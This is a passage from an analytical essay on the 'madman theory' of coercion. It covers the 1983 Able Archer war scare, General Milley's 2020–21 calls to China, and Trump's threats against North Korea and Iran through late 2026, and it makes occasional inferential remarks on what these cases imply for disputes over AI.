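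The Reagan administration did try to unsettle the Soviets. From February 1981 it sent aircraft and warships close to Soviet borders at irregular intervals, in a programme so secret that officials avoided writing anything down. Fischer says the programme was meant more to keep the Soviets guessing than to signal American intentions. Squadrons flew straight at Soviet airspace and turned back at the last minute. In the spring of 1983, Navy aircraft practised a bombing run over a military installation on a small Soviet-held island in the Kurils. This resembles Ellsberg's unpredictable blackmailer, except that the Americans attached no particular demand to the flights, so the Soviets could not stop them by meeting a demand.

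### The search for signs of an attack

Andropov responded to the threat he described with RYaN, whose name abbreviates the Russian for "nuclear missile attack." The National Security Archive (2018) quotes his instruction to the KGB "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy." Agents abroad were to look for signs that Western governments were preparing for war.

The list of signs grew long. Analysts in the Soviet bloc wanted to know about unusually full car parks at government buildings, large blood drives, officials all leaving a dinner party at once, museums evacuating their treasures, and farmers slaughtering livestock in large numbers. Most of these have ordinary explanations, and a spy in Washington could find some of them in any week.

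Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said the KGB also expected its foreign stations to report alarming information even when they didn't believe it. He said his station at first ignored the requests, then saw that Moscow was serious and sent some reports that may have fed the fear. The US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board later called this a self-reinforcing cycle, in which worried leaders asked for more reports, which worried them further.

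Scholars disagree about how much the reports influenced Soviet leaders. Miles thinks they had very little influence. RYaN was mainly a plan to have computers weigh the evidence, and in 1983 it belonged to a KGB research institute. A month before the November exercise, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told the Stasi that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken." Officials did not finish the list of 292 indicators until 1986, and the Stasi's spy chief considered RYaN a waste of time.

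Miles makes a good case that nobody would have launched missiles on the advice of this computer system. But human reporting could still spread alarming rumours while the computer system was unfinished. Fischer cites Yuri Shvets, a former KGB officer in Washington, who wrote that information from RYaN went into the daily briefing books for the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee.

### Able Archer and the Soviet alert

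Able Archer 83 was the last in a series of NATO exercises that autumn. In its scenario, Soviet forces had invaded Western Europe and used chemical weapons, and NATO officers rehearsed the decisions and messages that would lead to a nuclear strike. It was a command-post exercise, conducted mostly on paper and over communications links. NATO held one every year, but the National Security Archive (2013) identified at least four new components in the 1983 version.

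Soviet forces reacted more strongly than they had in earlier years. On the evening of 2 November, Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on heightened alert, with orders to arm one squadron in every regiment and have it ready to take off in 30 minutes. If every regiment complied, at least 108 aircraft would be armed. One squadron had trouble balancing its load, so American analysts suspected that it was carrying its wartime set of weapons for the first time. The head of the Soviet air forces also put the Soviet air army in Poland on alert. According to an American intelligence report, its measures "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons."

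These details come from a 1989 letter by Leonard Perroots, who was the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe during the exercise. The State Department printed the letter in its documentary history. On 5 November Perroots learned about the alert in East Germany, and his commander asked whether American aircraft should go on a real alert too. Perroots advised him to wait. He did not learn about the nuclear preparations in Poland until December, and wrote that he was unsure what he would have advised if he had known at the time.

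Perroots's caution may have mattered a great deal. In the exercise, American forces in Europe simulated an alert level called State Orange, and according to Gordievsky, KGB analysts had predicted that a real Western attack would begin from State Orange. If Perroots had recommended a precautionary alert, the Soviets would have seen real bombers getting ready just when that prediction gave them the most reason to suspect an attack. In October 1969, some American officers had similarly worried about a war game coinciding with a real nuclear alert.

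### Did Moscow expect an attack?

In 1984 American intelligence agencies concluded that Moscow did not really expect an attack. They thought the Soviet talk of war was mostly propaganda, meant to turn European opinion against new American missiles. The agencies reasoned that the Soviets would otherwise have alerted far more than some air units.

*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, strongly criticised this conclusion. After reading hundreds of documents and interviewing more than 75 American and British officials, the board found "a genuine belief among key members of the Soviet leadership" that the United States was seeking a superiority that might lead it to attack suddenly. It thought the Americans might have unknowingly put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" in 1983.

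The board's most useful argument was that analysts should consider both how likely each explanation was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. This argument holds whether or not the Soviet fear was genuine. Taking a bluff seriously would do Washington little harm, but treating real terror as a bluff could result in a nuclear war. In 1984 a careful analyst could therefore have thought propaganda was the likelier explanation and still recommended acting as if the fear might be real.

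The board was more cautious about Able Archer itself. Miles quotes it as saying that Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned" that the exercise was a cover for an attack, but that it was hard to gauge how concerned they were. The World (2015) points out that the board used no Soviet archives and interviewed no Soviet officials.

Miles searched the archives of the Soviet Union's former allies and found very little alarm. In an overview of Able Archer, the East German military described much of the exercise's script in advance and explained that the rehearsal of nuclear war did not reflect how NATO saw the international situation. Rainer Rupp, a Stasi spy at NATO headquarters, reported no sign of preparations for war. Czechoslovak military intelligence gave the exercise barely more than a page.

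The Politburo apparently wasn't alarmed either. It had held an emergency meeting in September after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, but its first meeting after the exercise dealt only with domestic matters. Miles also cites a false alarm on 26 September, when a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, dismissed the warning, and the General Staff agreed with him at once. Miles thinks officers who expected an attack would have argued with him, but acknowledges in a footnote that they may have distrusted a new computer system.

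His best evidence is that the Soviet alert ended, by his account, on 9 November, the day Able Archer moved on to nuclear weapons. Anyone who thought the exercise was hiding a nuclear attack would have stayed on alert at that point. But accounts of the dates differ. The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare*, drawing on the board's report, has the Soviet alert ending when Able Archer did, and the American report on the alert in Poland has the dates 2 to 11 November in its title. If those are meant as the dates of the exercise, they are probably wrong. A letter in Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) cites an Air Force report to show that the exercise was shorter, and Miles dates its nuclear scenario to 7–11 November. By his dates, the air alert began five days before Able Archer, so something else may have set it off.

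Miles also argues that most claims of a near-disaster go back to Gordievsky, who remembered seeing an urgent telegram on 8 or 9 November that nobody has found. This is a serious weakness, but it doesn't affect Perroots's evidence, because Gordievsky knew nothing about the air alert. The alert certainly happened, but its purpose is much less certain. The State Department's historians consider it "unclear" whether Soviet leaders or commanders really believed an attack was coming. The CIA's comments on Perroots's letter suggest another motive, which is that Andropov needed the army's support to win power and talk of an American threat helped him get it.

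The two readings are easier to reconcile if the fear was about the longer term. In January 1984 Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on Reagan's staff, wrote that Soviet leaders were not very nervous about an immediate war but were very nervous about the balance of power five or ten years ahead. Most of the evidence fits this view, which explains why Warsaw Pact defence ministers spent their November meeting discussing Western superiority rather than surprise attack. Such a fear is still concerning because it can lead to a preventive attack. The board reported that the RYaN computer model was supposed to warn when the Soviet Union had become so weak that striking first might be justified.

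### How an image changes what analysts see

Even if no Soviet leader was deceived in 1983, the episode is a useful example of how the mistake could happen. An analyst who sees a suspicious movement has to combine it with what he already believes about the other side. In probability theory, the rule is:

*odds of an attack after the sign = odds before × (chance of the sign if an attack is coming ÷ chance of the sign if it is only an exercise)*

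Suppose a certain pattern of military messages is three times as likely before an attack as during an exercise. An analyst who thinks the other leader is sane might put the chance of attack at 0.1 percent before seeing the messages and about 0.3 percent afterward. An analyst who thinks the leader is a fanatic might go from 5 percent to about 14 percent, which is reason to alert someone even if the messages come from an exercise.

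Much then depends on how well the analyst can tell an exercise from an attack. Exercises are supposed to look like war, so the messages alone may not help much, but inside knowledge does. The East Germans had the exercise script and a spy inside NATO, and Soviet officers monitored a NATO signal that they believed would reveal a real order to release nuclear weapons. This may be why Able Archer worried them less than it might have worried a government with worse intelligence.

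When a government has a bad reputation, its rivals can also mistake reassuring evidence for a sign of deception. The White House kept Reagan, Vice President George Bush and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of the exercise to show that it was only a rehearsal. This would reassure an observer who trusted the United States, but a suspicious one might think a government planning a surprise attack would do the same. American officials made a similar mistake when they took Saddam Hussein's secrecy as proof that he had weapons of mass destruction.

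Asking for more reports can make matters worse. If our second analyst receives another report that seems as alarming as the first, his estimate rises to about 32 percent. But if the reports come from two stations describing the same exercise, he has counted it twice. An agency that rewards alarming reports will produce many of these duplicates. The analyst may then recommend an alert, which the other side's analysts will have to interpret.

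The numbers here are invented, and no known document shows a Soviet analyst reasoning this way about Reagan. The documents do record the orders to look for signs and the air alert, but it is an inference that Reagan's image connected them. The fear began under Carter, so Reagan's image was probably only part of the reason.

### General Milley's calls to Beijing

The evidence about China comes mostly from General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who testified in September 2021 about two telephone calls to his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Conclusion of Military Operations in Afghanistan* (2021), Milley said that "concerning intelligence" had led American officials to believe the Chinese were worried about an American attack. He said he was certain that Trump did not intend one.

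Milley made the first call on 30 October 2020, four days before the presidential election, at the direction of Defense Secretary Mark Esper. He summarised his message to Li as "stay calm, steady, and de-escalate. We are not going to attack you." Eight people sat in on the call, and he circulated an account of it within half an hour.

On 31 December the Chinese asked for another call, which a Pentagon official helped to arrange for 8 January. A crowd of Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol on 6 January, six days after the request, so the riot cannot have been the original reason for it. Eleven people attended the call. Afterwards Milley told Secretary of State Mike Pompeo and White House chief of staff Mark Meadows about it, and briefed Christopher Miller, who had replaced Esper. In his opening statement, Milley did not mention telling Trump.

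Milley had reason to present the calls this way, because a new book, *Peril*, by the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, had called them secret and claimed that he promised to warn China before any attack (DW, *US General defends calls with Chinese military*, 2021). He told a House committee that he was "not going to tip off any enemy" to an actual plan, according to Task & Purpose (2021). He also sent the Senate committee a timeline showing that he had spoken to Li in December 2019 and April 2020 too (CNN, *Memos from Milley Show Timeline of Communications*, 2021). His claim that other officials knew about the calls is fairly believable, because he named several of them and offered the committee his phone logs and emails. It is harder to check exactly what he promised Li without a transcript.

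In his public statement, Milley didn't say which Chinese officials were worried or why, and he offered to discuss the intelligence only in a classified session. The Chinese officials may have thought that Trump was erratic, or that he might start a war to help himself in the election. They may equally have been reacting to American military activity near China and would have worried about any president. Senior American officials believed China was afraid and took the fear seriously enough to call, but the testimony doesn't prove that Trump's image caused it.

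Some people in Washington did worry about Trump's state of mind. On the day of the second call, Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, phoned Milley to ask about the president's ability to launch nuclear weapons. Milley answered that only the president could order a launch, but that the president could not carry one out alone. Milley also said he was not qualified to judge the president's mental health.

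### What reassurance does to a threat

Both American governments had an interest in calming their rivals. A week after Able Archer, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so paranoid about an attack that "we ought to tell them no one here has any intention" of launching one. In January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech about relations with Moscow. His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, later said that Reagan had long planned to build up American strength before negotiating, so the scare may not have changed his policy much.

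Reassuring a rival undermines a leader who wants to look dangerous. In the earlier example, the leader who seemed mad about everything failed because the target put the chance of a strike at 0.60 if it refused and 0.45 if it complied, too small a gap to make complying worthwhile. If a general then phones the target to say there will be no attack, and the target believes him, both probabilities might fall to nearly zero. A panicked first strike would be much less likely, but the target would have no reason to give in.

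A narrower promise would work better because it would strengthen the threat. If the general could persuade the target that it was safe as long as it complied, the probability of an attack after compliance might fall to 0.05 while the probability after refusal stayed at 0.60, and the target would give in. But the target would have to believe that the general could prevent an attack if it complied and couldn't if it refused. If he can restrain the leader, the target may expect him to do so after a refusal too, and if he can't, the target has little reason to trust his promise. Milley could tell Li what he believed Trump intended, but he told the senators that by law he was not in the chain of command.

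In a September 2021 letter to Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, Republicans on the House oversight committee complained that the reported calls raised concerns about America's ability to counter threats from China (House Oversight Committee Republicans, 2021). The complaint is reasonable as a general point about coercion, but it is less convincing about these calls, because there is no sign that Trump was then threatening to attack China unless it met some demand. The complaint would apply better to the promise of a warning that *Peril* describes. A rival that expects a warning can move its forces and protect what it values, so it has less to fear from an attack as well as less reason to expect one.

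## Trump's threats against North Korea and Iran

Nixon kept his madman strategy secret, but Donald Trump has talked about his in public for years. During his first presidential campaign, he said the country had to be "more unpredictable." At a dinner in 2018, he called himself a "madman," apparently only half joking, while discussing negotiations with North Korea. Asked in 2024 how he would respond to a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, he said he wouldn't have to, because Xi Jinping "respects me and he knows I'm fucking crazy." *The Limits of the Madman Theory* (McManus 2025) collects these remarks, along with one from a trade dispute in which Trump told his negotiators to warn the South Koreans that "this guy's so crazy he could pull out any minute."

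Trump has threatened both North Korea and Iran over their nuclear programmes. The two cases are useful for thinking about AI because each time he was telling a government to give up a technology it thought it might need to survive. An important difference is that North Korea already had nuclear weapons and Iran did not.

### North Korea, 2017 to 2019

In July 2017 North Korea tested two missiles that could probably reach parts of the American mainland. On 8 August Trump said North Korea had "best not make any more threats to the United States," or it would meet "fire and fury like the world has never seen." Taken literally, he was trying to deter North Korea from making threats, which was odd because it makes them constantly. Within hours its army announced that it was studying a plan to fire missiles into the sea around Guam, an American island with a large air base, but Trump did not attack.

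Kim Jong Un, North Korea's leader, put the Guam plan aside about a week later, and Trump called the decision wise. Trump's threat may have had some effect, though Kim may never have meant to fire. The threat did not stop the weapons programme. Over the next few weeks North Korea flew two missiles over Japan and exploded its most powerful nuclear device yet. Trump told the United Nations that he might have to "totally destroy" the country, and Kim called him mentally deranged. In late November North Korea tested a missile that could probably reach all of the United States, and Kim declared his nuclear force complete.

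In April 2018 Kim Jong Un announced a halt to nuclear and long-range missile tests. Trump may have frightened him into it, but the timing fits equally well with Kim having finished the tests he most needed. The UN had also tightened sanctions on North Korea three times in five months, with Chinese support, and South Korea's president had used the Winter Olympics to open talks. It is very hard to say how much of the change came from Trump's image as a madman.

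American officials were not sure Kim was sane either. McManus quotes H. R. McMaster, then Trump's national security adviser, as unwilling to "bet the farm, or a U.S. city" on Kim's rationality. Trump told the Philippine president that Kim "could be crazy." Schelling had pointed out that seeming irrational works best on an opponent sensible enough to give way. Each government therefore had some reason in 2017 to doubt that the strategy would work on the other.

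Trump agreed in March 2018 to meet Kim, cancelled the meeting in May and revived it about a week later. Part of the quarrel before the cancellation was about whether Kim would be safe if he disarmed. John Bolton, who had replaced McMaster, had suggested Libya as a model for North Korean disarmament. North Korean officials objected angrily because Qaddafi had given up his weapons programmes and then died in a rebellion that American aircraft supported.

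The United States demanded complete, verifiable and irreversible disarmament. At Singapore in June 2018, Kim promised only "to work toward complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula," with no timetable, no inspections and no list of what he had. In return, Trump promised security guarantees and suspended large military exercises with South Korea. They met again in Hanoi in February 2019, where Kim offered to close his main nuclear complex if the UN lifted its most important sanctions. Trump wanted more, and the summit ended without an agreement. Lower-level talks failed that October, and at the end of the year Kim said he no longer felt bound by his halt to testing.

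North Korea paused long-range missile tests until 2022, released three American prisoners and returned the remains of some soldiers from the Korean War. These were real gains for the United States, and the danger of war clearly fell after 2017. But North Korea kept its warheads and went on producing material for more. Kim also got the first meeting between a North Korean leader and a sitting American president. McManus thinks that he used his reputation for unpredictability to get it, and that it raised his prestige. If she is right, the summits may be better evidence that the madman strategy worked for Kim than that it worked for Trump.

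### Iran and the two-week pause

Trump's second administration began negotiating with Iran over its nuclear programme on 12 April 2025. Oman's foreign minister mediated, according to The Iran Primer. Trump had threatened to bomb Iran if it refused a deal, and had given it 60 days to reach one. Shortly after the deadline passed in June, Israel attacked Iran.

When reporters asked Trump whether he would join in, he said he might or might not, and that "nobody knows what I'm going to do." According to the BBC's *How Trump is using the 'Madman Theory'*, he let the world believe he had agreed to a two-week pause so that talks could resume, then bombed anyway. American aircraft struck Iran's main nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran fired 14 missiles at an American air base in Qatar, and a ceasefire began on 24 June.

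Trump's unpredictability probably helped the attack by catching Iran off guard. But surprise is much more useful for brute force than for coercion, because a government that expects two weeks and gets a few days has no real chance to comply.

Iran then suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, and kept inspectors out of the bombed sites (Davenport, 2026, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*). As a result, outsiders knew less about Iran's uranium after the strikes than before.

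### "A whole civilization will die tonight"

In January 2026 Iranian security forces violently put down large protests. The United States threatened to intervene and assembled its largest force in the region since the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The two governments held more nuclear talks in February but had reached no agreement when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Their stated aims were regime change and damage to Iran's nuclear and missile programmes, according to the House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026). The strikes killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader. Iran attacked Israel, American bases and several Gulf states, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil.

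Trump's demands changed during the war. On 6 March he wrote that he would accept only "UNCONDITIONAL SURRENDER." On 25 March Pakistan delivered a 15-point American proposal under which Iran would end its nuclear programme, limit its missiles, restrict its support for armed groups abroad and reopen the strait, in return for sanctions relief. Iran rejected it and made its own proposal, which asked for guarantees against future attacks, compensation for war damage and recognition of Iranian sovereignty over the strait. Trump then threatened to destroy Iran's power plants and bridges if the strait stayed shut.

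On 7 April, with a deadline set for that night, Trump posted that "a whole civilization will die tonight, never to be brought back again" (Kluth, *The Iran war is all about psychology*, 2026). A ceasefire was announced shortly before the deadline (Chatham House, *US–Iran ceasefire*, 2026). Iran agreed to stop fighting for two weeks and to open the strait.

Trump's threat against Iran is probably the best single piece of evidence for the madman theory in his record. He made an extreme threat with a demand and a deadline, and Iran came to an agreement just before the deadline. But Pakistan had proposed a ceasefire plan two days before Trump's post, and the United States had reportedly been pressing it to arrange a pause. Iran had rejected that plan and proposed ten points of its own, including compensation and an end to sanctions, which Trump called a "workable basis on which to negotiate."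 So Trump had also changed his position, and both governments claimed victory.

Trump also got much less than he had demanded. By 9 April Iran was again stopping ships, and it blamed Israeli attacks in Lebanon. In *Trump's Madman Diplomacy Isn't Working on Iran* (2026), Benjamin Giltner, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that the strait had been open before the war. In his view, the threats failed even to undo the closure that the American attack had caused.

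### The June memorandum and the return to fighting

Peace talks in Islamabad failed on 12 April, and the next day the United States began blockading Iran's ports. Trump extended the ceasefire indefinitely on 21 April, but American aircraft struck Iran again on 7 May after Iranian attacks on US warships. On 17 June, Trump and Iran's president signed a memorandum that was supposed to lead to a final settlement within 60 days.

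The text reproduced in Iran Watch's *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) falls far short of unconditional surrender. Washington agreed to lift the blockade, allow Iranian oil exports, negotiate an end to all sanctions and help develop a reconstruction plan worth at least 300 billion dollars. Tehran agreed to let commercial ships through without charge for 60 days and repeated that it would not build nuclear weapons. It also agreed to deal with its enriched uranium, at a minimum by diluting it inside Iran under IAEA supervision. The two sides left the question of further enrichment for the final deal. The memorandum does not mention Iran's missiles, and it commits each government to stay out of the other's internal affairs, which is hard to reconcile with regime change.

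Davenport reports that Trump also softened his position on enrichment. He had wanted a permanent ban, but in June he suggested he would accept a 15-year suspension. Hussain's *2 wars later, US-Iran nuclear diplomacy returns to square one* cites non-proliferation experts who thought the new talks would largely resume the ones Washington had broken off in February.

Vice President JD Vance was more positive. Dawn's *War returns to Iran with Israel, US strikes* (2026) reports that he said on 18 June that 12.5 million barrels of oil had passed through the strait the night before and that Iran's nuclear programme had been "completely destroyed." If the oil figure was accurate, the shipments were a real benefit while they lasted. His claim about the programme is harder to accept, because inspectors could not visit the sites and the memorandum had to deal with a stockpile of enriched uranium.

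The ceasefire broke down within about two weeks, when the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and retaliated. On 8 July Trump said the accord was "over" and threatened to "hit them hard tonight." American forces struck within hours, according to RFE/RL's *US Strikes Targets In Iran Hours After Trump Vows To Hit 'Hard'*. Hansard's *Iran Conflict* (2026) records a British minister condemning Iranian attacks on the territory or vessels of Bahrain, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait.

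The United States resumed its blockade in mid-July. *US and Iran seek Hormuz compromise as Trump keeps military option open* (Eichner and Ben Ari, 2026) describes how Oman and Qatar tried to arrange a compromise over the Strait of Hormuz later that month, while Trump kept open the option of new attacks. There was another truce in August, according to Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026). By the end of that month, Trump had lost interest in the June terms and preferred economic pressure, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). The House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026* (2026) found no talks on ending the war.

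In early December 2026 the two sides are still in a standoff. Mines and Iranian restrictions keep many ships out of the strait. An estimate in Стандарт's *Пробив*, a Bulgarian news report, puts traffic in the week to 18 November about 65 percent below its prewar level. On 22 November Trump said he was inclined to resume strikes after the New Year if there was no deal, and he warned that American forces would sink Iranian ships that tried to break the blockade, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump inclined to resume Iran strikes after New Year if no deal*. IBTimes UK's *Trump Delays Iran Decision to January* quotes Iran's military chief as responding that if anyone attacks Iran's energy facilities, Iran will destroy oil terminals across the region and there will be nothing left to pass through the strait.

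Here are Trump's main threats against Iran and what became of them:

| When | Threat | Demand | Iran's response | Did he carry it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Bombing | A nuclear deal within 60 days | Negotiated but did not agree | Yes, on 22 June, during an apparent pause |
| January and February 2026 | Military intervention | Stop killing protesters, then accept nuclear limits | Crushed the protests and kept negotiating | Yes, on 28 February |
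| March and April 2026 | Destroying power plants and bridges, then "a whole civilization" | Reopen the strait and make a deal | Accepted a two-week ceasefire but kept restricting ships | No |
| 8 July 2026 | "Hit them hard tonight" | Apparently none, since he had declared the ceasefire over | More fighting, then new talks | Yes, within hours |
| 13 July 2026 | A 20 percent toll on ships using the strait | Apparently an end to Iran's latest moves there | Probably none, because he dropped the idea so quickly | No, he dropped it a day later |
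| November 2026 | New strikes after the New Year | A deal "acceptable to me" | Threatened the region's oil terminals | Not yet decided |

### Was it a strategy?

James Boys, a researcher at University College London who has written a book on the madman theory, thinks Trump may be using it deliberately. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory* (2026), he credits the approach with new trade deals and higher defence spending by allies. He also mentions the White House's phrase "purposeful strategic ambiguity" and argues that nobody can be sure Trump won't follow through on a threat, because he so often has. Trump left international agreements, imposed huge tariffs and bombed Iran's nuclear sites after people had assumed he was bluffing.

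The record on Iran partly supports this, since Trump carried out three of the six threats in the table. But Boys also says that Trump was acting on views he had held for decades. If so, rivals could have predicted much of what he did by reading his old interviews, and he would be an example of Ellsberg's extreme preferences rather than a sane man pretending to be erratic. Boys also expects opponents to call Trump's bluff increasingly often, and he asks how anyone who thought a leader was mad could expect to settle a crisis by negotiating with him.

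In April 2025 Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, made a narrower claim about tariffs, saying that Trump's approach is called "strategic uncertainty" in game theory, which means not telling the other side where you will end up. Seitz and Talmadge (2025), in *Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work*, quote him and are unconvinced. Hiding the lowest offer you would accept is ordinary haggling and can work well, but hiding what you want is different. Seitz and Talmadge point out that Trump has justified his trade measures against Canada by citing its defence spending, its efforts against fentanyl smuggling and its trade practices, so a Canadian government that wanted to give in could not tell which concession would satisfy him. Iran had much the same problem in the spring of 2026, when the demand changed from surrender to a 15-point plan, and then to opening the strait.

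It is hard to know how much of this Trump planned. His officials have an obvious reason to describe improvisation as strategy, and his critics have one to do the opposite. Trump's own boasts don't settle the question, and they may make the act less convincing, because a man who explains how useful it is to seem crazy sounds calculating. But this matters less than one might think, because Iran's leaders only had to judge whether Trump would attack and whether giving in would stop him, not whether he was really unstable.

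Trump's best results have come from allies. Members of NATO, the Western military alliance, agreed in 2025 to spend 5 percent of their national income on defence and security, which the BBC attributes partly to Trump's volatility. Ukraine granted the United States rights to its minerals after Trump berated its president in the Oval Office. But these countries depend on American protection, so Trump did not need to seem mad for them to believe he might withdraw it. Russia, which does not depend on American protection, kept fighting in Ukraine whatever Trump said. Seitz and Talmadge likewise attribute Britain's trade concessions to America's economic strength.

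McManus does think Trump's image as a president who might do anything could help in one way, by making it riskier for China and Russia to rely on their nuclear weapons to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan or a NATO country. But she warns that in a nuclear crisis, the same image could lead either government to strike first.

### What rivals learn from reversals

A leader who makes many threats gives his opponents practice in judging them. In April 2025 Trump dropped his most extreme tariffs after the markets fell, and Wall Street reportedly began using the acronym TACO, for "Trump Always Chickens Out." By May, Drezner (2025) was arguing in *The Madman Theory Plays Itself Out* that Trump had become much easier to predict than in 2016. In January 2026 Trump threatened to take Greenland from Denmark by force, then backed down. Tabatabai and Drennan (2026) report in *Understanding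 Trump's Coercive Foreign Policy* that some European officials credited their own unity and toughness, which included talk of $108 billion in retaliatory tariffs. Those officials naturally prefer this explanation, but if other governments believe it too, they have learned both that Trump sometimes backs down and how to make him do so.

Giltner compares Trump to the boy who cried wolf. A made-up example shows how quickly a leader can lose credibility this way. Suppose a target thinks a leader is equally likely to be a true madman, who carries out 80 percent of his extreme threats, or a bluffer, who carries out 10 percent. The target puts the chance that he will carry out his first threat at 45 percent. If it defies him and nothing happens, the chance for his next threat falls to about 23 percent. After a second empty threat, it falls to about 13 percent. In the earlier arithmetic, the target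 gave in only if refusing raised the chance of a strike by more than 20 percentage points. After two empty threats, it would therefore refuse his next demand even if it were certain that complying would prevent a strike.

However, one fulfilled threat would bring the figure back up to about 30 percent, and Trump has fulfilled several. Iran had already seen him order and then cancel a strike on it in June 2019, and have its most prominent general killed about six months later. It is also unclear whether April 2026 should count as a reversal. A leader who holds off because the target gave in is keeping his promise, and he has shown that he was bluffing only if the target refused. Trump's supporters and Iran's leaders can each claim that the other side gave in.

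Iran may also have learned which of Trump's threats to take seriously. He has repeatedly carried out air strikes and blockades but dropped the stranger or more extreme ideas. Raw Story, an outlet very hostile to Trump, reports in *'Madman' Trump alarms expert after backing down from 'infelicitous' threat* (2026) that the toll on shipping lasted a day. A government that noticed this pattern would prepare for more bombing and ignore talk of ending its civilization. That would weaken a madman strategy, whose purpose is to make people believe threats that go beyond what a normal leader would do.

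A month before the war began, the political scientist Andrew Latham made a similar argument in *Trump's erratic, chaotic shifts in strategy follow a long tradition* (Latham 2026). He lists three advantages that Nixon had: news travelled slowly, Soviet leaders feared miscalculation, and the American government usually looked orderly, so strange behaviour stood out. Trump's threats reach everyone at once, and his opponents already regard the world as unstable. Latham also suggests that the 1969 alert made Moscow more cautious, but no good Soviet evidence supports this. His point about orderliness seems right, because a president who is constantly erratic cannot easily signal that a particular threat is different.

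Giltner adds that Iran could see the United States running short of weapons. In just over four weeks, he writes, American forces fired about 850 of roughly 3,100 Tomahawk cruise missiles. The country makes only about 90 a year, so replacing them would take more than nine years. He concludes that this had already left Trump's threats without force, which goes too far. More than 2,000 Tomahawks remained, the United States has many other weapons, and it struck Iran again in May and July. Still, a shortage makes it harder to threaten a long campaign, particularly for a country that also wants to keep enough missiles for a possible war with China.

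### Attacking during negotiations

Seitz and Talmadge borrow Pauly's example of a police officer who shouts, "Stop, though I may decide to shoot anyway." Iran's leaders had reason to hear American demands this way. The United States attacked Iran in June 2025, when Iran thought it had two weeks, and again in February 2026, during a round of talks. Trump had also withdrawn from an earlier nuclear agreement in 2018, while inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying.

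Iranian officials told mediators in 2026 that they did not want to be "fooled again" and worried that new talks might be a cover for more attacks, according to an Axios report cited by a nuclear scholar in Dawn. The scholar argues that the war has damaged diplomacy over nuclear weapons generally. Both governments promised in a June memorandum to refrain from threats, but Davenport notes that Trump soon threatened to resume the attacks if there was no final deal, in apparent violation of the ceasefire.

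Iran's bargaining is consistent with this distrust, but also with simply wanting its benefits early. Under the memorandum, negotiations on most of the final deal could begin only after the United States started to lift the blockade, release frozen money and allow oil sales. The memorandum also called for a binding UN resolution at the end. In September 2026 Iran proposed a seven-day timetable, later cut to two days, in which Washington would meet its commitments first and Iran would then open the strait. Tehran had its own record of breaking commitments over shipping.

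In January 2025, before either attack, McManus predicted that Iran and North Korea would cling more tightly to their nuclear programmes if they thought Trump might try to overthrow them, however believable his threats were. In 2026 regime change became one of the stated aims of the war, and Iran still had not given up enrichment. Her prediction held up, but this supports her theory only modestly, because Iran had also refused to give up enrichment under much calmer presidents.

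The attacks may even have made nuclear weapons more attractive to Iran. Michael Desch, an American political scientist, told the BBC after the 2025 strikes that he thought Iran was now highly likely to seek a bomb. He expected its leaders to treat Saddam Hussein and Qaddafi as warnings and Kim as the example to follow. Iran still denies that it is developing nuclear weapons, and nobody outside the country can currently check whether that is true.

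### Persona or bombs?

The United States used force to damage Iran's nuclear sites, kill its supreme leader and cut off most of its trade. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step* accepts that the strikes set back the nuclear programme but argues that no attack can remove Iran's ability to build a bomb. The damage did not depend on Iran thinking Trump was mad, since any president with the same military could have inflicted it.

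It is harder to tell whether Trump's persona made Iran concede anything it would otherwise have refused. By April 2026 Iran had been under heavy attack for more than five weeks. Trump had bombed the country twice and killed its head of state, so its government had reason to believe he might attack again even if it thought he was sane. His image therefore probably added little to the fear his record had already created. Iran already thought a strike was likely if it refused, but it lacked confidence that complying would make one much less likely.

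Trump's temperament can't be completely separated from his record of using force. A more cautious president might never have ordered the strikes, so his temperament may be part of the reason he had a record to fear. But that would reflect a real willingness to use force, and a leader who only pretended to be willing would not get the same results.

Economic pressure also makes it harder to tell what effect Trump's threats have. The US Treasury says its sanctions campaign has ruined Iran's economy, and the currency has lost more than 60 percent of its value in under a year, according to Republic World's *'Enemy Aggression Will Be Met with Immediate and Extensive Response'*. If Iran does make a deal in 2027, the sanctions and the blockade will be at least as plausible an explanation as Trump's posts.

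Iran's leaders also watch the limits on what Trump can do. In the same report, an army spokesman says that the enemy has found coercive diplomacy ineffective and war costly, and points to the Republicans' losses in the November elections. The spokesman has every reason to say this in public, but JNS's *Trump wants 'real deal' with Tehran that is 'acceptable to me'* (2026) reports that Vance also blamed the war for the defeat.

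The comparison between North Korea and Iran may be the most useful one for AI. Trump used some of his wildest language against both countries, but he attacked Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, several times and held summits with North Korea, which had them. There were other differences, including Israel's role and the danger to Seoul from North Korean artillery, and two cases can't prove much. Still, the two countries' ability to retaliate differed more than Trump's image did between the two disputes. A nuclear-armed government whose data centres were threatened would probably notice that it resembled North Korea more than Iran. This is an inference, since neither dispute was about AI.

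## Leaders called mad in the press and their disputes, 1986 to 2010

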